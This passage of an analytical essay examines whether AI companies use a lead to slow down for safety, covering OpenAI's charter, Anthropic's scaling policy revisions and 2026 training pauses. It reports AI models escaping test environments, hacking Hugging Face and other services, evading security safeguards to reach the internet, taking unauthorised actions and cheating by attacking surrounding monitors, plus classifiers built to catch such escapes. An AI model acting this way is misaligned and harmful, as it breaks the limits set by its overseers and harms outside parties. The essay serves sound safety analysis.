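The biologists came closest, but they had an advantage that AI companies lack: in 1974 almost nobody was making money from recombinant DNA. Then Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and several groups began racing to copy the gene for insulin in bacteria. Early in 1977, only two years after the scientists' agreement at Asilomar, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with a group at Harvard, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

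## What have AI companies promised to do with a lead?

Most leaders in the historical cases decided whether to hold back only when they faced the choice, but AI companies have made some promises in advance. Anthropic has promised to delay its work if it is clearly ahead with a model that can greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's best-known promise applies when somebody else is ahead.

### OpenAI's promise to help a careful leader

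OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI feared that developers would race through the last stage of building AGI without time for proper precautions. If a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but the promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better than even chance of succeeding within two years.

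A follower that kept this promise could give the leader far more time. Suppose a leader is two months ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the next company. If OpenAI drops out, the lead grows to seven months, and OpenAI's researchers can help with the safety work.

OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and is close to success. But OpenAI decides whether a project meets these conditions, and it can keep competing if it doubts any of them. OpenAI made no promise about how it would use a lead of its own. It wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, which is a reason to gain a lead and keep it. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI has never acted on its promise to help a rival.

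### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for each. Both frameworks let the company use weaker safeguards if its rivals do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind set fewer conditions in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant companies adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on what the others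 did.

This reasoning is sound for some risks. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, refusing to help protects few people. The reasoning is weaker for misalignment, because a company that aligns its own model removes one source of danger whatever its rivals do.

A company that is clearly ahead can't use OpenAI's exception for its newest capabilities, because no rival has released anything comparable. It would have to keep its full safeguards until a rival caught up. But neither company promised to do extra safety work if it was ahead.

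### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment stayed in the policy through version 2.2 in May 2025, though a footnote in version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without them.

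The promise had some effect even without a pause. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, mainly to prevent misuse of its AI for chemical and biological weapons, and it reports that the cost was reasonable.

Version 3.0 replaced the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
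- The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development partly because of competition. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

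### Karnofsky and his critics

Karnofsky, who wrote the 2022 plan for a careful company, defended the change. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its RSP. He wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards faster, and to serve as trials for rules that governments could later adopt. In his view, their main purpose was never to make a company stop on its own.

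Karnofsky thought this pressure worked when a target was ambitious but achievable. His example was Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which many departments had to cooperate on, and the RSP gave them a reason to. The later targets included protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic thought it might need those protections within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have them ready without stopping development, potentially for years. A policy like that puts pressure on staff to find that a model is below the threshold, because any other finding would trigger a requirement they cannot meet.

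Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would persuade anyone. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look deluded, and companies just behind it would take the chance to overtake it. He argued that a leader that seems likely to win can propose a truce more credibly than a company that has already stopped. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has described them in a private document, but he did not trust himself to turn them into a rule.

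Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the old promise as binding. One recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not change course. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who used the same image to describe what Anthropic would no longer do. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, reports that some outsiders now consider such promises from any AI company worthless.

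Other critics questioned the idea that a careful company must keep up with careless ones. One argued that a company has stopped being careful if it goes as fast as it can because its rival does. Another pointed to Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

Karnofsky is probably right that a requirement nobody can meet leads to evasion. That is a reason to change the requirement, but it does not show that a pause would have been a mistake. The critics have the better case about the promise itself, because Anthropic withdrew it before having to sacrifice much to keep it, and nobody found out whether the company would have stopped.

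Karnofsky did not believe that a policy like this would make any leading AI company slow down much on its own, so he saw little harm in admitting this. He acknowledged that a few developers far ahead of everyone else might slow down somewhat.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic kept only that case. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The last row of this table covers a case that none of the three commitments addresses.

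| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor near that level can make a strong safety argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it matches them |
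| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific | No, but it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The situation in the last row is probably the most common, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and know little about one another's internal safeguards.

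A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This can happen if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It can also happen if Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities improving at double the rate they would without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate they ever sustained over at least three generations of models without that help. In this second case, automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

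"Twice as fast" means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company moving twice as fast would make that gain twice in one year, for a total gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

Anthropic narrowed this test in July. The threshold is not met if AI tools have made Anthropic's research dramatically faster but new ideas have become so much harder to find that overall progress is no faster than before. A leader could therefore hand over a great deal of its research to AI without triggering the promise to delay.

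If the first row did apply, Anthropic would have to spend the delay on security as well as alignment. It would need a strong argument that even hackers backed by the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing the model. Security would probably have to reach roughly the second-highest of RAND's five levels. The argument would also have to cover malicious employees with full access, including the chief executive. On alignment, Anthropic would have to argue that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and consider that the models might have manipulated much of the evidence.

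The delay would therefore start at about the same point as the pause in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, which is also when stopping would hurt the company most. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, recursive self-improvement is its core business plan, and it would lose to its rivals without it.

### The threshold determination of November 2026

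Anthropic announced in its prospectus, a document for investors, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

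One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The two findings are compatible because the system card covers one existing model, while the prospectus covers the company's overall pace and future models, and the policy allows Anthropic to rely on what it expects.

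Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, when it expected them or how large an acceleration it foresaw. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, an evaluation group that had seen the unredacted version, calculated from the private figures that it was a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

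The determination may satisfy the first half of the lead condition, depending on how soon the expected models arrive. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly that it has this evidence or that the condition holds. According to Zinner, the company told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

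The available evidence suggests the opposite, since Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model and OpenAI seems to have sped up too. If two companies speed up together, both may reach the threshold at about the same time, and then neither has to delay under a clause like Anthropic's.

Under the old policy, version 2.2, Anthropic would probably have had to stop, or amend the policy in a hurry, less than nine months after the date it actually replaced it. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before it continued. Karnofsky thought the safeguards planned for that level were out of reach in the time available.

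Anthropic is delaying training until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It did not need the lead clause to do this, because it also reserves the right to pause in other circumstances.

### Who decides whether Anthropic is ahead?

Anthropic itself decides which situation applies, though it acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgment. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, makes judgment calls about the policy and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough.

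Anthropic also judges its own models' abilities, sometimes on thin evidence. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The employees knew the work well, but their employer's plans depended on the answer.

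Anthropic's commitment makes a delay harder to start than to end. The company has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and such evidence is scarce because rivals are secretive. If the evidence is unclear, it may carry on. Once begun, a delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a rumour about a rival's new model could be enough to end it.

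The clause doesn't define "soon" or "significant". Suppose Anthropic has a nine-month lead and its rivals keep their pace. If six months is the shortest significant lead, the promise requires a delay of at most three months. If one month counts as significant, the delay can last eight months. If "soon" means within a year, a nine-month lead doesn't trigger the promise.

Greenblatt and Larsen would also end a pause before the lead runs out, but only after weighing the remaining danger. Under Anthropic's clause, the obligation ends once the lead is too small, no matter how dangerous the model still is.

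One rule makes it harder for Anthropic to use competition as an excuse. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead largely because other companies' systems pose that risk anyway, it must describe in a published risk report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the report. This is probably a stronger check than the lead clause, because it applies when Anthropic is not ahead.

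Karnofsky described the commitments about competitors as a way to signal intentions, with small benefits and small downsides, and did not think they would solve the coordination problem. He wanted to avoid a rule that could force Anthropic into a very damaging pause that nobody thought wise. Amodei has made a broader promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise sets no threshold and depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

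### Who could enforce the promise?

It is unclear whether any outsider could enforce the lead clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but Anthropic meets such requirements through other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator probably could not use that law to enforce the lead clause unless one of those documents repeated it.

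The Trust has the most power to act. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board, so it could replace directors who ignored the policy. But Mowshowitz reads the original prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He sees the Trust as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

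A company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so other shareholders could neither force Anthropic to keep its promise nor vote down a pause that the founders wanted.

Employees may matter more in practice. They can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them receive the full risk reports. Outside experts must also review a report on a highly capable model if the public version leaves out important information. The experts have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop a launch. The policy also calls for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good.

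Anthropic can also change the promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, but doesn't need its consent. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce the end of its promise to delay and resume training on the same day. It has amended the policy four times since version 3.0.

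## What have AI companies done while ahead?

AI companies have delayed their models many times, but few of these delays used up much of a company's lead. How much of the lead a delay uses up depends on which step the company puts off.

A company that delays a release can keep using the model internally and training the next one. It gives up revenue but none of its lead in capability, and the lead may even grow because rivals can't distil from a model they can't access. Delaying internal use shrinks the lead if the model would have sped up the company's research. Delaying training can shrink it more, unless other research continues and makes up most of the lost time.

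The purpose of a delay also matters, because a company could hold back a model for a year to improve its classifiers and know no more about alignment at the end. A classifier is a smaller AI that spots and blocks dangerous requests. It is one way to prevent misuse, where people do harm with a model, whereas alignment work tries to keep the model itself from doing harm that nobody asked for.

### Four early delays

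In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news, so it released only a small version at first and then larger ones over nine months. Outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model, and OpenAI built a tool to detect its writing. In August, two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI's lead had been about six months at most.

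OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it trained the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and more than 50 outside experts looked for ways to make it misbehave. Some of this was alignment work, but it also made GPT-4 a better product, so it is hard to tell how much of the wait was for safety. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect. OpenAI released the model without the extra delay, even though rivals took about another year to match it.

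Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by May 2021. Its executives turned down researchers who wanted to release it, citing the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google also had commercial reasons to wait, since it had a very profitable search engine and a reputation to protect. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google told its staff that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted, and it opened a chatbot to the public in March 2023.

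Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. In the meantime, the company published a method for training a model to criticise and correct its own answers according to written principles. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

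| Model | Likely lead | Wait | Main use of the time | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Six months at most | 9 months for the full version | Misuse | Little sign of misuse, and others had copies |
| GPT-4 | More than a year | 7 months | Misuse, alignment and product quality | OpenAI judged it ready |
| LaMDA | Unclear | 22 months | Quality, fairness and reputation | ChatGPT |
| Claude | Unclear | About a year | Alignment research | Rivals had released similar models |

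Anthropic's delay most closely matches the argument for a careful leader, because the company gave up a chance to be first and did alignment research instead. But all four delays only postponed releases, and all three companies kept developing stronger models.

### Less time for testing in 2025

By 2025 the gap between the leading companies had narrowed. In April that year, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing dangerous capabilities from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some o3 testers had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, though that may be true only of the tests it already knew how to run.

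Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each led for a time that year. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro topped a popular chatbot ranking in March, and Google published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI's Grok 4 led several public tests in July, and xAI published no safety report on it until August. Both companies may have done more testing than they published, but neither visibly used its lead to do extra safety work.

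### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic gave access only to a closed network of partners, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security holes.

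Anthropic was clearly ahead in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judges that the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several normal release cycles. But that compares two Anthropic models, so it doesn't show how far Anthropic was ahead of other companies. OpenAI said in August that its Astra model might have reached the highest cyber rating in its own safety framework, so Anthropic's lead was probably no more than four or five months.

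Most of the time went to cyber defence. Anthropic's partners could look for holes in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reports that Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in early April.

The alignment check was much shorter. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring the model's internal use. The company had worried about what the model might do on long tasks with network access, and acknowledged that this was hard to test quickly. A review of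 several weeks might have caught some of that behaviour.

Anthropic did assess alignment in other ways. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, covers how the company monitored training and whether the model could keep secrets or hide its reasoning. But the alignment review held up Anthropic's own staff for a day, compared with the months that the public waited for a model of this kind.

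Anthropic kept making stronger models after it restricted access to Mythos. By August it had an internal-only model that it considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On 1 September it released Mythos 5.1, still only to approved partners, and Fable 5.1 to general customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had skipped the UK institute's pre-release tests this time.

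### The training pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI responded by delaying training and a release.

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training after pre-training, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Smaller training runs continued, but OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August.

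OpenAI also slowed Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading company committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI had warned that Astra might be dangerous enough for its highest cyber rating. 25 days later, on 1 September, it confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

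OpenAI spent much of the pause on security. It isolated risky work from the internet and, for its stronger models, extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they have to stop the model's activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI will keep using this extra compute after the pause, so it is a small, permanent version of the slowdown that Bostrom expected from making a system safe.

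OpenAI also worked on misuse and alignment, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives separate results for each. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models faced extremely hard hacking exercises and had a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement in alignment on this kind of task, but the pause can't account for all of it, because OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects.

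Anthropic also had incidents. Its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic blamed on "motivated reasoning". The model had kept concluding that it was in a simulation, even after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet.

On 19 August, a day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the pause lasted several weeks and applied to the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Anthropic had also suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased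 models and, briefly, its own tests.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of this training could resume because the company had built a classifier to detect attempts to escape or exploit an environment, and had designed it so that training would not reward models for evading it. A few environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or improve the classifier.

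Neither company had a clear lead at the time. They had not agreed to pause together, but both slowed down after the July incidents, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. The incidents had also exposed faults that the companies needed to fix before they could safely continue. These pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will interrupt training after a frightening accident, but weaker evidence that a leader would do so without one.

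*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wanted companies to slow down "proactively" next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents.

OpenAI had another incident in September, when an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Lotz reports that the company again delayed training its most powerful models. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI also paused evaluating those models and said that it had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage.

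### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is the closest any company has come to slowing down in advance. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided that they needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay.

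The announcement covered several measures, which affect the company's lead in different ways. Some of them had begun earlier, though news reports sometimes treated the announcement as one six-week pause.

| Measure | Main purpose | Does it spend the lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying pre-training by at least six weeks | Security of model weights, and alignment | A little |
| Pausing general releases of new frontier models | Misuse | No |
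| Limiting internal use of one frontier model | Testing, monitoring and control | Yes, if the model would have sped up research |
| Moving staff from model-building to safety | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Probably |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Slowing recursive self-improvement | Yes, if Anthropic keeps it up |

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) focused on the general releases, which Anthropic held back because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls the delays to release and internal use "costly". In that passage, he doesn't name any of the models or say how long either restriction would last.

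The security work has produced the clearest results so far. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic had repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems and built computing clusters with tightly limited access to make its models harder to steal. This should help with a real danger, but a company also has a commercial reason to protect its most valuable property from theft.

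The alignment work is harder to measure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports staff numbers given by Amodei. In the preceding months, dozens of technical employees had moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams. Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It is not clear how many of them would work on alignment, because the total includes security engineers as well as alignment researchers.

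These transfers may matter more than the six weeks, because they are indefinite and won't end in January. They also avoid a repeat of what happened after 1945, when few American weapons scientists switched to working on the dangers of the bomb.

### Why six weeks might cost only three days

Amodei called the delay to a single training run "very substantial" for so close a race, while the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two to three days later as a result.

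Delaying the pre-training run by six weeks sets Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because its other research continues. Its researchers can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments, prepare data and improve existing models with reinforcement learning. They may also be able to use the chips set aside for the run. When pre-training starts in January, they can apply what they have learned since November, so the model should be better than if they had started earlier.

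Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast, delaying it by *d* days loses about *d* × (1 − 1/*k*) days of research at the faster speed. This formula is a rough illustration, much simpler than the AI Futures Project's own model. By this formula, a 42-day delay loses 2.4 days if the new model speeds up research by 6%.

The delays from a 14-day waiting period can add up, because it applies to every important new model. If three models in a row each made research 50% faster, waiting 14 days for each would set research back 4.7 days each time, or 14 days in total. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate for full automation of AI research. That estimate assumes the company keeps the waiting period throughout the fastest phase of progress.

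Anthropic has not promised to do that. It calls its two-week waiting period an experiment and will apply it only to models that advance the frontier. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long. Lifland still welcomes the trial as practice for a longer wait. The rule could also give safety researchers a short head start, because it covers only research that makes later models more capable, and they could presumably use the new model during those two weeks.

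How generous Anthropic has been depends on whether it gave up six weeks or three days. At the pace of its internal models in autumn 2026, a full stop of six weeks would mean forgoing about five points on its version of the Epoch index. That is more than its public lead over OpenAI, so Anthropic could fall behind. A three-day stop would mean forgoing about a third of a point.

If the AI Futures Project's estimate is roughly right, the delay is worthwhile, because Anthropic gets six weeks to make its next model safer and gives up very little. But giving up so little is weak evidence that the company would spend a large part of its lead. The estimate covers only the training delay and leaves out any effect of moving staff.

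### Would the gap have happened anyway?

Companies do not pre-train large models continuously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and few people considered that a pause. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic's delay was similar, since the company might have just finished pre-training new models and want the time and computing power for their later training anyway.

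Public information about Anthropic's models is consistent with this. In November its best internal model was seven points ahead of the best one it had released, so it did have something to work on. But a company in this position could also have started another run, and no public evidence shows whether Anthropic had really planned to begin in November.

Other commenters gave reasons to believe Amodei. RogerDearnaley pointed to the staff transfers and the security work, which a company would hardly need if it only wanted to disguise a gap in its schedule. Jacob Young thought an employee would expose such a public claim if it were false. Afterimage expected Anthropic to be honest for now, because lying would destroy the trust people still have in it for very little gain, but was less sure it would stay honest in the last few months before superintelligence.

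These are reasonable arguments against an outright lie, but they are less convincing against a milder possibility, that Anthropic delayed the run when it had unusually little to lose by waiting. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could help settle this. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and says they have access like that of employees. If they could see the training schedule from before the decision, they could report whether the company changed it.

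RogerDearnaley also explained why Anthropic might accept a small delay and refuse a large one. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. They would then want to go only as fast as they needed to in order to stay ahead of rivals. The numbers are the commenter's, but the reasoning fits how Amodei describes his position. He calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" and wants the whole industry to slow down.

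### What it cost, and who followed

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage, which fits the AI Futures Project's low estimate. They may also have liked the security work, or thought the company would face less hostile regulation if it looked responsible.

Customers may be harder to reassure. Before Anthropic went public, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic and OpenAI's talk of slowing down had unsettled some startups that depend on their models. A longer pause in releases would give these customers a reason to try Google or a Chinese open model.

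Anthropic was also under pressure from people who cared about safety. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Shortly before the flotation, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the first day of trading. The announcement may therefore have been partly an attempt to repair its reputation. If so, the safety work would be no less useful, but a leader may do more of it under strong public criticism.

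On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They disclosed the September pause but do not appear to have announced a new delay to match Anthropic's. Google DeepMind and xAI do not seem to have announced comparable training delays in 2026 either. Google had a similar reason to stop, because its models were among those that escaped from test environments over the summer.

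Over the weekend before Amodei's essay, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Nolan reports that some experts dismissed some of the claims as probably overblown, and Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. According to Gangwar, Anthropic then published a paper on the subject and said it had no real-world consequences.

Anthropic can extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. That would be a harder decision than delaying for the first six weeks, especially if Anthropic had finished the security work but not the alignment work and a rival had just released a better model.

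## What would make a leader more likely to slow down?

AI companies have slowed down after accidents, or for a few weeks when doing so did them little harm. A leader might give up more of its lead if someone else required a long pause or made one less harmful to the company. The United States could widen its lead over China, make all American companies slow down together, or agree on a common pace with China.

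| Route | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves | Time it might provide, according to supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the lead over China | China is too close behind | American rivals, and no duty to slow down | A lead of 12 to 24 months |
| Bind all American companies | A company that pauses loses to American rivals | China can keep going | About a year |
| Agree with China | China overtakes during a pause | Each side has to check the other | About ten years |

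### A longer lead over China

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies less cautious and governments less willing to regulate, because both fear falling behind. Anthropic also thinks Chinese companies are less careful than American ones. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When US government testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

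Anthropic wants the government to close gaps in the chip controls, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

None of this would oblige anyone to use the extra time for safety. In the hopeful scenario for 2028 in Anthropic's paper, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. If the country were slowing down to spend its lead on alignment, the gap would be shrinking. Americans instead use their lead to sell AI abroad, strengthen their cyber defences, deter aggression and set international rules. Some of those rules might concern safety, but the paper does not propose a slowdown.

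Better security could help with both the lead and safety. AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from able to keep out hackers backed by a foreign state, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might have it almost immediately. If they slowed down while they improved their security, they might have a larger lead when AI became superhuman.

Four months after *2028*, Amodei called for slowing AI progress and keeping the export controls. The controls would make a slowdown easier, because a longer lead over China would give the government more time before China caught up. But an American company would still have American rivals a few months behind it.

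### One rule for every American company

In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Amodei and several companies' chief scientists. The main criticisms it collected were that the signatories were naive about China, that the rules might protect the companies they were meant to restrain, and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop on its own.

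The last criticism is only partly fair, because each company can stop its own work but not its competitors'. The signatories also asked for the means to slow down later, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei thought more capable agents that were equally misaligned could cause a catastrophe.

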